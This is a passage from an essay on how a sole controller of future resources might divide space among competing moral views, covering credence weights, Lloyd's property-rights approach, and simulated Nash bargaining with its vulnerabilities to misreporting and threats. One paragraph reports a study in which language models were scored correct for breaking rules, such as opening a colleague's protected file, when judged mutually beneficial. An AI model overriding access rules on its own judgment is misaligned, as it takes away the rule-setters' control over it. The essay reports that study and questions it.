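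Credence weights are safe only if the controller forms its credences carefully. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022) describes a similar problem with pension funds. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. A controller that spread its confidence evenly over the theories it was shown would make the same mistake, and splitting a theory into several versions would again increase its share.

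Credence weights also no longer protect against differences in how theories are counted if the theory with the most credence takes everything. Under the rule called My Favourite Theory, a person who is unsure about morality follows the theory she finds most likely. In Lloyd's example, she gives 1 percent credence to each of 98 theories that recommend act A, and 2 percent to one theory that recommends B. She therefore does B, although she is 98 percent sure that A is better. If she counted the 98 theories as one, she would do A instead. Lloyd notes that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise the same difficulty in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), as a problem of theory individuation. Defenders of the rule, such as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), therefore need a way to tell when two theories are one, as does a controller that uses equal weights.

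One possible test counts two theories as one if they never recommend different acts in any choice that will actually come up. This may work for a private person, who mostly faces choices on which many theories agree. But the sole controller is choosing the whole future, so almost any difference between theories will matter sooner or later. Forethought lists questions on which even people who start from similar views could disagree, such as what wellbeing is, which goods besides wellbeing count, and exactly how extra amounts of a good lose value. People who reflected for long enough might each end up with a different view, in which case equal weights per view would again become equal shares per person. Lloyd himself treats a moral theory as a complete and consistent set of claims about morality, so any disagreement at all makes two theories.

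Tideman's test can be adapted too. The two homebody sects look like clones, because each ranks the other's way of life just below its own, and Tara and Rui find both equally useless. But rankings leave out how much people care. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best might each rank the other's future second and still consider it nearly worthless. If the AI merged them, they would have to split one block of resources between two projects, and neither project could use what went to the other.

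The AI could instead measure the overlap and merge two views whenever a single use of resources would be, by each view's standards, at least 95 percent as good as the best use. This would merge similar utilitarian views, but view A may overlap enough with B, and B with C, while A and C don't overlap enough with each other. The AI would then have to choose where to divide them. If every view got an equal share, the number of galaxies Christians get would depend on whether Christianity counts as one view or several hundred, and no fact about Christianity settles that. This is a strong reason to avoid equal weights.

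### Property rights for moral theories

Lloyd's paper is the most developed case for credence weights. He wrote it for individuals, but the method also applies to the controller of a universe. His main example is a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours charities fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks it is appropriate for her to split her donations 60 to 40.

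Few existing theories support his view. My Favourite Theory gives everything to global health. The most popular rival, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option under each theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence. Suppose that, under each theory, a dollar to its preferred cause is five times as good as a dollar to the other. With 60 percent credence in the theory that favours health, and *h* percent of the money going to health, the average score is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when health gets all the money.

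Lloyd proposes a market instead. An imaginary agent represents each theory, is certain that it is true, and owns a share of the resources equal to the person's credence in it. Agents can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts with each other, and the person should do whatever the agents end up doing together. Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty resembles scarcity in economics, where people with conflicting wants compete for limited goods. Markets handle scarcity well if everyone starts with a fair share, because trade then removes waste.

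Much of the benefit of giving each value system a share comes from trade. In one of Lloyd's examples, two agents representing different theories own 50 units each. The first theory gets 10 points per unit spent on X and loses 10 per unit spent on Z, while the second gets the reverse. Both get 9 points per unit spent on Y. If each agent spends its units on its favourite, both theories end up with zero points. If the agents sign a contract to buy only Y, both theories get 900. The agents can also trade influence over time, with each giving way on the choices it cares less about. If a controller releases space in stages, one agent could give up its share of the first stage in return for a larger share of the next.

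Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) show in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that fixed shares can produce bad results without contracts. In their example, a donor is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong and favours funding contraception. If she gives half her money to each, one half produces births and the other prevents them, so the result is no better than burning the money according to either theory. Buying malaria nets would have been better according to both. Dividing the universe among moral theories in proportion to credence could cause the same problem on a far larger scale, with one share full of new people and another devoted to offsetting them. To prevent this, the controller would have to let the shareholders make agreements, and would then have to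 enforce them.

Lloyd tentatively proposes choosing which agreement the agents should reach by a method called Position Maximin. It considers only efficient deals that leave no agent worse off than it would be without a deal. An agent's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of those deals that it likes no more than that one, and the method picks the deal that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. Because the method needs only rankings, it can handle theories that don't put numbers on outcomes.

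But it handles satiable views poorly. Suppose the controller gives the three views in our example equal credence. The possible deals give the homebodies anywhere from a third of the home unit to all of it, and Tara and Rui divide the rest. The method gives each view an amount of space near the middle of its range, so the homebodies get only about two thirds of the home unit. They lose a third of what they want so that Tara and Rui can each gain about a sixth of a unit, or 0.0017 on their scores. Kaczmarek and colleagues replace this method with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of gains and here gives the homebodies the whole home unit.

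The main objection to Lloyd's approach is that we don't treat other kinds of uncertainty this way. If a donor is 60 percent sure that one pill works better than another, and all else is equal, she should buy only the first, because spending 40 percent of the money on the other would lower the expected benefit. Lloyd replies that a gambler who maximises expected winnings can rely on good and bad luck to even out over many bets, while a moral theory that is wrong today will be wrong in every similar case. He also denies that different moral theories share a common scale, which is needed to calculate the average that the objection depends on.

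Another objection is that Lloyd's method ignores how much more one theory might have at stake than another. Suppose a theory were identical to one the controller already takes seriously, except that everything mattered a hundred times more. Averaging would give the new theory much more influence, but Lloyd's method gives it the same share. He accepts this because he thinks "a hundred times more" has no meaning across theories. For example, average utilitarians want the highest average happiness, while total utilitarians want the highest total. These quantities can differ by a factor of billions, and no fixed exchange rate between them seems right in all cases. Lloyd admits that this is controversial. If he is wrong, a controller that uses his method may give far too little to the view with the most at stake.

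Ignoring the stakes also benefits the controller. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. Under averaging, even a tiny credence in its religion could send all the money to the charity, because the stakes would be so high. Under property rights, a view with one millionth of the controller's credence starts with one millionth of the resources, and its followers gain nothing by claiming higher stakes.

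They can still gain by persuading the controller, since its credences determine the shares. A controller that is 99 percent sure of its own view gives that view 99 percent of the universe. It should therefore try to learn more before it divides anything. Lloyd's agents would support this because each is certain that its own theory is true and expects an honest inquiry to confirm it. In the X, Y and Z example, where a deal is worth 900 points to each agent and full control is worth 1,000, both would give up to 100 points to consult an infallible oracle.

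The controller may learn more after dividing the resources. Lloyd thinks a person's current credences should count, because she should not be ruled by "the dead hand of her past credences." A theory she has stopped believing would lose influence, even if an earlier deal had favoured it. A donor can easily apply this rule to next year's donations. A controller who had already divided up galaxies would have to either take back settled space, which would make everyone's ownership insecure, or leave the mistake in place.

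### Dividing by kind instead of quantity

Under all three weightings, the homebodies get distant space they don't want. The controller could avoid this by asking what kind of resources each group wants. As Forethought points out, groups may want different things from space. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve especially beautiful regions. Some may also be more willing than others to wait for their resources. People who tolerate risk could accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

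The simplest version serves the satiable views first. The AI works out how much each of them needs to be almost fully satisfied, starts with the one that needs the least, and divides the remainder among the linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for this because satiable views need so little. If a million views each needed a galaxy, they would take 0.005 percent of the 20 billion galaxies in reach. In the example, the homebodies get the home unit and score 1. Tara and Rui divide the other 99 units and score 0.495 each. This is the same result that trade achieved, but it doesn't require anyone to trade.

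The rule gives people an incentive to claim that they are easy to satisfy. Tara could report that 60 units would satisfy her completely and that anything less would be worthless. The AI would then serve her before Rui, who admits to wanting everything, and leave him with 39. The controller could refuse to treat any view that needs more than one unit as satiable. But splitting is a problem here too, because Tara could then register 99 small views, each requiring only her project in one particular distant unit, and end up with all the distant space.

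A better repair is to set aside a fixed total for satiable views, say 1 percent, and ration it if their claims exceed it. Tara could then gain at most that 1 percent by lying about being satiable. The homebodies could still lose out, because small claims from Tara might use up part of the reserve. The AI would have to check whether claimants really want what they say they want, which makes the rule less safe against lies than a headcount.

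The shares also depend on when the AI asks people what they want, since people with modest wants now may want much more once they are rich. If the AI asks early, many people will look satiable and the linear views will get nearly everything. Fewer people will be content with a home galaxy if it asks after a century of great wealth. A controller that wanted agreement in exchange for few resources would therefore ask early, and people who later wanted more could fairly complain that it took advantage of their limited imagination.

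### Near for the ordinary, far for the strange

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay from 2025, applies this idea by arranging the cosmos in shells around Earth. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values concern a limited amount of physical space near Earth over the next million years or so, while exotic values can be pursued in distant galaxies, the far future and simulated worlds. The centre is our own world without extreme poverty or factory farming. The next shells contain people who live for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then virtual worlds. The outermost shells contain minds designed purely for wellbeing and, finally, matter arranged for purposes we might not understand.

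A footnote gives a simple model in which all the near resources are worth 100 points to mundane values and all the distant ones are worth 1, with the reverse for exotic values. Either side would get 101 points if it had everything. Splitting both kinds of resources evenly gives each side 50.5 points, while giving all the near resources to mundane values and all the distant ones to exotic values gives each side 100.

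The essay also appeals to a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", the idea that nobody should look at the best future and grieve for something lost. It therefore argues for dividing space rather than time. If mundane values had the whole universe for a million years and exotic values then took over, people's descendants would have to give up every home and holy place.

The author puts the chance of such a future at about 5 percent, the product of four estimates: 75 percent that resources go to the values that care most about them, 50 percent that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, 45 percent that they still want different resources, and 30 percent that the arrangement lasts. A sole controller could bring about the first two by decree, and the other two multiply to about 14 percent. However, the author didn't make these estimates with a controller in mind, and an AI that enforced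 the division would probably make it last longer.

The 45 percent is more worrying. Mundane values could start to compete for distant space if people want to outrank their neighbours, or if they tell their AIs to make as much money as possible. The essay suggests that rivalry might do less harm than it seems, because people show off with expensive things, and scarce land near Earth would cost far more than distant stars. People might also change their values after long conversations with a superintelligence. The essay concedes that the scheme would then satisfy wants that people would have outgrown on reflection.

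The essay's proposed firewalls between the shells make this harder to correct. They are meant to protect ordinary life from outside influence by keeping people near the centre from learning what lies beyond. The essay acknowledges that this keeps people in worse lives than they could have, and suggests moving them to an outer shell when they die if they would agree on reflection. But people who don't know about the rest of the universe can't ask for a larger share of it while they live. A controller could keep the arrangement of shells and drop the firewalls.

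The map also doesn't distinguish between having unusual tastes and wanting to live far away. Someone might want a mechanical body and still want to live near her grandchildren. When a reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, the author replied that they might, if their neighbours objected to immortal robots.

### When two views want the same place

A critic in the comments objected that the essay starts from an attractive picture and works backward to arguments for it. He also thought it avoided the hardest problem, that some people's utopias are worse than nothing to others. One person may think wild nature is full of suffering, while another may consider life in a fully managed environment a form of torture. The author replied that such conflicts are rarer than they look, because people who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about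 suffering everywhere, and so care far more about distant space than about Earth. But he had no good answer for a view on which any suffering on Earth spoils everything. The critic wasn't satisfied, because some people loathe wild nature and others revere it, and any actual future will disappoint one group.

The author's example of a conflict is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple there, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Both groups want the same piece of ground, and a perfect replica in another galaxy would satisfy neither. Dividing resources by kind cannot help, because both groups want the same kind. Abundance cannot help either, because a believer who cares only about the site would not accept a billion galaxies in exchange for it.

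Weights don't settle such a case either, because half a temple beside half a mosque could be worthless to both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss two ways to make indivisible choices. One is to hold a lottery in which each view's chance of determining the choice equals its credence. The other is to carry out the option most likely to win that lottery. One of the three philosophers finds it plausible to leave grave moral choices to chance, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Always choosing the more likely option avoids the gamble, but it gives a view with 51 percent credence the whole site and a view with 49 percent nothing.

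If one side also wants something other than the site, such as control over other holy places, the controller could offer it that in return for giving up its claim. If neither side wants anything else, the controller has to disappoint one of them. It could leave the mosque where it stands, but that favours whoever happened to hold the ground when the controller took power.

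## Simulated Nash bargaining

If a controller hands out shares, much of the benefit comes from the trades people make afterwards. The controller could skip those trades by having the AI work out which deal the parties would have struck if each had had some power of its own, and then carry out that deal. The parties would not need to meet, make offers or keep promises.

The AI needs a model of what each party wants, a list of what the resources could produce, and an assumption about what each party would get if the talks failed. It also needs a theory of how bargaining ends, because many possible deals are usually better for everyone than no deal. The most common choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

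### The formula

Write *u*ᵢ for the utility that party *i* gets from an outcome, and *d*ᵢ for the utility it gets without a deal. The list of all the *d*ᵢ is the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Nash proved his result for two parties, but as Vohra and Ray (2025) note in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, it extends easily to any number. To give some parties more influence than others, the AI raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight. The parties may also agree on a lottery between outcomes, in which case *u*ᵢ is an average over the possible results.

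Nash did not just assume that a product was fair. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only this formula meets them all. Treutlein (2023) reviews them in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how civilisations too far apart to communicate might still cooperate:

- **Efficiency.** No other outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
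- **Scale.** Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten, or adding five to them, changes nothing.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties swap names, they swap results.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice the same.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose the homebodies bargain as one party with Tara alone, and neither side gets anything without a deal. The formula gives the homebodies the home unit and Tara the other 99. The scale condition lets us measure Tara's utility in blocks of 99 units, so this deal is worth 1 to each side. Under every other possible deal, the two sides' utilities add up to less than 2.

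In an easier problem, the two sides could have any pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less. The two sides are interchangeable in that problem, so symmetry and efficiency require the deal that is worth 1 to each. The real problem has fewer options but still includes that deal, so the independence condition requires the same answer.

### What the ten people get

With all ten people in the bargain and a disagreement point of zero, the AI maximises *h*⁸ × (*t*/100) × (*r*/100). The exponent is eight because eight people share the homebodies' score. The homebodies get the whole home unit, and Tara and Rui get 49.5 units each, so the scores are 1, 0.495 and 0.495.

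The product responds to percentage changes in people's gains. If the AI moved a hundredth of the home unit to Tara, each homebody's gain would fall by 1 percent, while Tara's would rise by only 0.02 percent. Splitting the distant space evenly is best because any move away from an even split reduces one party's gain by a larger percentage than it increases the other's.

The exact weights matter little to the homebodies. Against linear rivals, a satiable view of the simple kind gets everything it needs as long as the share of resources it needs is no larger than its weight. The homebodies need one unit in 100, so a weight of 1 percent would be enough. They have 80 percent if the AI counts people and a third if it counts views. The rest of the resources go to Tara and Rui in proportion to their weights. With the credences used earlier, 50 percent for the homebodies' view, 40 for Tara's and 10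 for Rui's, the scores would be 1, 0.792 and 0.198.

*Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) notes that when each party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the parts, the Nash solution matches the result of a market in which everyone starts with the same budget. If the three views have equal budgets, the homebodies spend everything on the home unit, and Tara and Rui each spend everything on 49.5 distant units, so the home unit costs as much as 49.5 distant ones. A controller that distrusts simulated negotiations could therefore hold a simulated auction and get the same answer.

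Adding the parties' utilities works less well here than multiplying their gains. It requires putting everyone on a common scale. It would also leave the AI indifferent about how to divide the distant space, but if Tara's numbers were 1 percent higher than Rui's, she would get all of it. Adding can even leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal. In an example from Treutlein, two players each get 0 without a compromise. Adding their utilities, after adjusting both to have the same variance, selects an outcome worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other.

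The best-known alternative from bargaining theory, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, each would score just under 0.5. The homebodies would lose half their home so that Tara and Rui could each have another quarter of a unit. Defenders consider this solution fairer because a party never loses when its best possible outcome improves. But it seems a poor rule for a universe in which some people want very little.

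The Nash formula has no special rule for wants that cannot be divided. In the Temple Mount dispute, for example, the product is highest when each side has a 50 percent chance of getting the site. Suppose an eleventh person cares only that all 99 distant units stay empty. The formula would give her a one-in-three chance of that, and Tara and Rui would split the space if she lost. Tara and Rui would then average 33 units each, the same as if a third person with a linear view had joined instead.

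### Copying a real bargain or designing an ideal one

A controller might simulate a bargain to reproduce the deal people would have reached if nobody had gained sole control. This would appeal to a controller that thinks it owes people what they lost through its rise. Alternatively, it might simulate an ideal negotiation in which everyone has equal standing, whatever power they actually had.

Theory gives some reason to use Nash's formula for the first aim. Treutlein describes models in which the parties take turns making offers and face some risk at each step that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks toward zero, self-interested bargainers end up at the Nash solution. But the answer depends on the disagreement point. If Tara and Rui have equal weight, each gets their fallback plus half of the distant space left over. Suppose that without a deal Tara would have seized 50 units and Rui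 10, leaving 39 to divide. Tara then ends up with 69.5 units and Rui with 29.5, so she keeps her entire 40-unit advantage.

Forethought argues that any bargain depends sensitively on the distribution of power and on what would happen without agreement, and that both change over time. A simulated bargain would therefore reflect facts with little moral importance, such as which countries had the most computer chips in a particular year. It would also give nothing to anyone who would have had no power, such as animals, except where someone powerful cared about them. The AI would also have to estimate how a conflict that never happened would have ended, and nobody could check its estimate.

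An ideal bargain avoids these problems by giving all parties equal weight and equal fallbacks. In the example, it makes no difference whether the fallback is nothing or an equal share for each person, because Tara and Rui are in the same position either way. In other cases the choice of fallback matters a great deal, and it is partly a choice between moral views. Suppose the AI assumes that the universe stays empty without a deal, and one party cares only about preventing suffering. An empty universe is already perfect for that party, so no deal can improve on it. The product of gains is then zero for every possible deal, and the formula gives no answer. Treutlein uses a version in which the product omits parties that cannot gain, but no deal may put them below their fallback. This party could then veto any use of space that caused any suffering. If the AI instead assumes that failed talks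 lead to a terrible war, the party loses that veto, because it would prefer many deals that involve some suffering to the war.

Another objection to the ideal version is that nobody agreed to it. Contracts are binding partly because people agree to them, and a simulated agreement doesn't bind anyone. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) defend simulated agreements by arguing that basing decisions on terms that people with different values would accept keeps one party from imposing its view on the rest. Real negotiation among everyone affected is usually impossible, so they want AI systems to approximate it, sometimes with simple rules and sometimes by simulating the bargain. They suggest the Nash product as one way to define the ideal.

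They also tested whether language models can do this. In half of their 240 test cases, everyone benefits if the AI breaks a rule, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague cannot be reached. Models told to follow rules often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all of them right but wrote the most text. This is weak support for using the method here. The researchers wrote the cases and chose the right answers using mutual benefit as the standard, so a prompt that asks for mutual benefit had an advantage. The hard cases also have an obvious answer because the person whom the rule protects would gladly waive it, whereas Rui would not waive his claim to Tara's galaxies when dividing resources.

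Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) provide better evidence that people find the formula fair. *Intuitions of Compromise* asked American adults to imagine a health department choosing among three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts, for instance by cutting the cost of a medical visit. Participants picked the "best compromise." In one scenario, one proposal saves one group $1 and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 against $153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

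The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favored different proposals. Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to these scenarios. Some participants saw charts and others saw only numbers.

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Areas, which illustrate the sum | 76% | 12% |
| Volumes, which illustrate the product | 67% | 18% |
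| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent. The product also did better than both a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible and sums with a penalty for inequality. People who saw the area chart favored the product even more strongly than people who saw no chart, although the chart should have pushed them toward the sum.

Moore and colleagues don't claim that people multiply in their heads. Participants may simply have been avoiding proposals that leave a group with almost nothing. The product penalizes those proposals too, because the smallest possible benefit in these scenarios was 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the product unchanged. Participants also judged benefits measured in common units, such as dollars or days. They didn't have to compare a garden with a galaxy or decide what should happen if the talks failed. The results suggest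 that a controller could explain the Nash solution to ordinary people without outraging them, but not that people would accept its results if it were used to divide the universe.

### When the bargain takes place

The date of the simulated bargain can change the outcome completely. Forethought observes that if Nash bargaining happened now, people with a few strong wants and a mild desire for more might settle for the few things they want most. Once they are rich, they already have those things, and their remaining wants may be linear.

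To see how large this effect can be, suppose the homebodies also have a slight interest in distant space, which they would like to fill with gardens. Their score is now 0.9 times the fraction of the home unit they hold, plus 0.1 times the fraction of distant space used for the gardens.

Suppose first that the bargain happens at the outset, with everyone's fallback at zero and one vote per person. The homebodies get the home unit and score 0.9. Adding one distant unit would raise each homebody's gain by about 0.11 percent, a total of 0.9 percent for the eight of them. Giving up that unit would reduce Tara's or Rui's gain by 2 percent, so the homebodies get no distant space.

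Now suppose the homebodies own the home unit before the bargain. Their fallback is 0.9, so only the gardens count as a gain. Eight of the ten people want gardens, and the formula gives them 80 percent of the distant space.

| When the bargain takes place | Homebodies | Tara | Rui | Distant units for gardens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Once the home unit is theirs | 0.98 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 79.2 |

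Nobody's tastes have changed, but Tara and Rui each lose four fifths of what they had, falling to 9.9 units, so that the homebodies can gain 0.08.

The early bargain has the higher total score, but the homebodies can reasonably object to it. They gave up the distant space because the simulation treated their home as something they might lose. In reality, people already live on Earth, and a decent controller would not evict them for rejecting a deal. On this view, a fallback of zero adds a threat that no one would make. Tara could reply that she has as much claim to the home unit as anyone, and that the homebodies should count it as part of what they received.

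The advantage of bargaining early also disappears if there are enough homebodies. If they outnumbered people with linear views by more than nine to one, they would win some distant space even in an early bargain. With 98 homebodies, one Tara and one Rui, the gardens would get 80 percent of distant space. In Forethought's toy model, where only 2 people in 10,000 want to fill the universe with one of two rival projects, the gardens would get 99.8 percent if everyone else mildly wanted them. A controller that wants to protect rare linear views therefore can't rely on bargaining early. It would have to give value systems weights that don't depend on how many people hold them. If the three views had equal weight, the gardens would get nothing in an early bargain and a third of distant space in a late one.

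### Gaining by being hard to please

Under Nash bargaining, people can gain by pretending to be harder to satisfy, whereas under a rule that serves satiable views first, they can gain by pretending that a little would satisfy them. Suppose Tara tells the AI that her utility grows with the square root of her space, so that four times the space is only twice as good. The AI now calculates that a 1 percent increase in her space raises her gain by only half a percent, so it gives her 33 units and Rui 66. Someone whose utility really grows this way can therefore raise her share from 33 units to 49.5 by claiming a linear view. If everyone does the same, the AI can't use the simulation to find out who would be content with less.

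If the simulated parties can't agree on lotteries, Tara can get more than 49.5 units by claiming to be even harder to please. She can reuse a lie that worked against the satiable-first rule, that 60 units would satisfy her completely and anything less would be worthless. Any deal that gives her less than 60 then makes the product zero, so she gets 60 and Rui gets 39. If lotteries are possible, the deal with the largest product gives her an 82.5 percent chance of 60 units, which is 49.5 on average. Against an honest linear rival with the same weight and a fallback of zero, no false claim about how her satisfaction grows with space can get her a higher average. A controller should therefore let the simulated parties agree on lotteries, even if it dislikes them.

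Parties can still gain from other lies. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a party can exaggerate its fallback, meaning how well it would do without a deal, so that the others offer it more. In our example, Tara gains half a unit for each unit by which she overstates her fallback. A sole controller can prevent this by assigning the fallbacks itself, but only if it no longer aims to copy a real bargain.

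Tara can also get more by registering two parties that both want her project, because the product then contains her gain twice. She would get 66 units and Rui 33. With *k* entries, she would get *k*/(*k* + 1) of the distant space. Equal weights per value system had the same weakness, and both rules require deciding when two views count as one.

The arithmetic also works in reverse, which game theorists call Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three people want space for three separate projects. Under Nash's formula, each gets a third of the 99 units, or 33. If two of them bargain as one party and share what they win, they get half between them, or 24.75 units each. Both lose by uniting, whereas workers form unions to gain bargaining power, so this result looks like a mistake if the AI is copying a real bargain.

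Counting a shared goal twice is sometimes right, however. Treutlein considers three players dividing one unit of surplus, two of whom want the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half, and Treutlein objects that a goal held by two players should get more. Nash's formula gives it two thirds. The extra weight seems right if the second supporter is a real person and wrong if she is an entry that Tara made up, but the formula adds it in both cases.

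*Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) describes a mechanism called Partial Allocation, which removes the incentive to lie about values by withholding part of each party's bundle, sometimes a large part. The AI first computes the Nash solution, then decides what fraction of its bundle each party keeps. To find that fraction for Tara, the AI multiplies together the utilities that everyone else gets when she takes part, and divides by the same product computed as if she were absent. The more her presence reduces the others' utilities, the more she loses. Every party still gets at least 1/*e*, about 37 percent, of its utility under the Nash solution.

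If the three views count as three equal parties, Rui would have 99 units without Tara instead of 49.5, so Tara keeps half of her bundle, or 24.75 units. Rui gets the same. The homebodies reduce the others' shares very little, so they keep 98 percent of the home unit. The AI withholds about half of the universe. With many equal rivals with linear utility, the share of its bundle that each party keeps would fall toward 37 percent, and the AI would withhold almost two thirds of the space they wanted.

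| What happens | Tara's units | Rui's units |
|---|---|---|
| Tara reports honestly | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| She claims a square-root utility | 33 | 66 |
| She demands 60 units or nothing, without lotteries | 60 | 39 |
| She makes the same demand, with lotteries | 49.5 on average | 49.5 on average |
| She enters as two parties | 66 | 33 |
| Partial Allocation, with honest reports | 24.75 | 24.75 |
| Partial Allocation, with Tara entering as two parties | 29.3 | 14.7 |

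As the last row shows, Partial Allocation doesn't stop Tara from gaining by entering twice. It also leaves open who gets the space it withholds. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* mentions the mechanism's designer, the government and the public as possible owners. If the controller keeps the space, it gains from every conflict between claimants and has a reason to invite more of them. If it returns the space to Tara and Rui, they have a reason to lie again. An AI that can learn what people want in another way, such as by studying how they live, would probably lose less by accepting some dishonesty than by withholding space.

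### Parties that disagree about facts

So far the parties have disagreed only about values. If they also disagree about how the world works, a bargain between them will include bets. Critch studied two parties that build a machine to act for both of them. He proved that if their beliefs differ, it is generally inefficient for the machine to give each party a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. An efficient machine must calculate each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs, and shift weight over time toward whichever party better predicted the machine's observations.

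In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split. To carry it out, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the color the robot sees. After it sees red, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's.

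Now suppose that Tara is 90 percent sure there is life in the most distant galaxies, and Rui is 90 percent sure there isn't. A Nash bargain between them would give all 99 units to Tara if the AI finds life and all 99 to Rui if it doesn't. Each now expects 89.1 units, almost double the 49.5 they expected before. But there is no more space than before, and one of them will end up with nothing.

It is hard to see why a controller should want this bet, because it gives the universe to whoever was right about alien life, which has little to do with whose project is better. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That makes sense for two countries negotiating today, but a controller with a superintelligent AI could tell both parties what the evidence shows before the simulation starts, which might remove much of the disagreement. The controller could also tell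 the AI to simulate what each party would want if well informed. This would prevent most bets, but some people would object that the AI was no longer bargaining for them. For example, a religious group that expects a prophecy to come true might not recognise a well-informed version of itself.

### Threats

The disagreement point is fixed in Nash's 1950 model, but the parties choose it in his 1953 model. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain from the point that these commitments produce.

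Simulated Nash bargaining rewards threats. When Tara and Rui divide the 99 distant units, Tara's share is half of (99 + her fallback − Rui's fallback), so she gains from anything that lowers Rui's fallback more than her own. Suppose each would hold 25 units without a deal, so they agree on 49.5 each. Tara then commits to an attack that would leave her with 20 units and Rui with none if they fail to agree. The deal now gives her 59.5 units and him 39.5, so she gains ten units without carrying out the attack. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes a similar pattern in several well-known bargaining solutions, which derive everyone's payoff from imaginary contests where the parties split into two camps and each camp tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

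A threatened player can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players who act in their own interest get 3 each. The second player can commit to an action that would give the first player −3 and herself 2. Bargaining from that outcome gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, even though a deal giving each of them 4 was available.

Forethought worries that threats could destroy much of the value of a future with many independent powers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to protect her credibility. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, so even a small fraction of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the universe. If Bob always gives in, he may lose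 most of his resources. People with the correct moral view might be especially reluctant to threaten others, which would put them at a disadvantage.

A controller that faithfully copied such a world would have to torture animals whenever the simulation predicted that Alice would. No controller that wants to do good should accept this. The controller could instead give Alice what her threats would have won without carrying any of them out, but she would still be rewarded for being willing to torture.

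The natural response is to leave threats out. The controller can then claim to copy the deal independent parties would have made only if those parties would have found a way to ban threats. They might have, since most people would be safer under a ban, but Forethought doubts that every party would accept one or that it would last. Treutlein suggests another reason to ignore threats. Rational parties should refuse to give in to coercion, and if everyone reliably refused, threats would be pointless. But this applies to ideal bargainers, and real people do pay ransoms. A controller that leaves threats out has therefore mostly stopped copying a real bargain and is designing an ideal one. I think that is the better aim, because a more faithful copy would differ mainly in rewarding cruelty.

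Leaving threats out is hard because the AI has to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal. If Tara won't help Rui unless he pays her, she may be extorting him or selling him a service. Treutlein notes that the difference depends on what we take to be the normal outcome without a deal.

Diffractor has proposed the ROSE value, which tries to avoid this problem by making the outcome insensitive to a party's power to destroy what others have. If Tara has a button that wipes out part of Rui's utility, the payoffs are the same as they would be without the button. But the ROSE value can return several answers to the same bargaining problem, so someone has to choose among them, and some conditional threats still work against it.

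It can also deprive honest sellers of a fair price. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Refusing to hand it over helps nobody, so it looks like a threat, and the customer has to pay only a cent. The result again depends on when the bargain takes place, because the baker can recover the cost of the ingredients only if he makes the deal before he bakes. A simulated bargain would likewise underpay anyone who had already spent years building something that others want.

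### Groups that could walk out

Real negotiators can also leave in groups, but Nash's formula accounts only for what each party could get alone. Treutlein gives an example with three players who would each get 3 on their own. The first two could get 5 each by working together. The third gains a lot from their help but can do little in return. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so in a real negotiation the first two would leave together.

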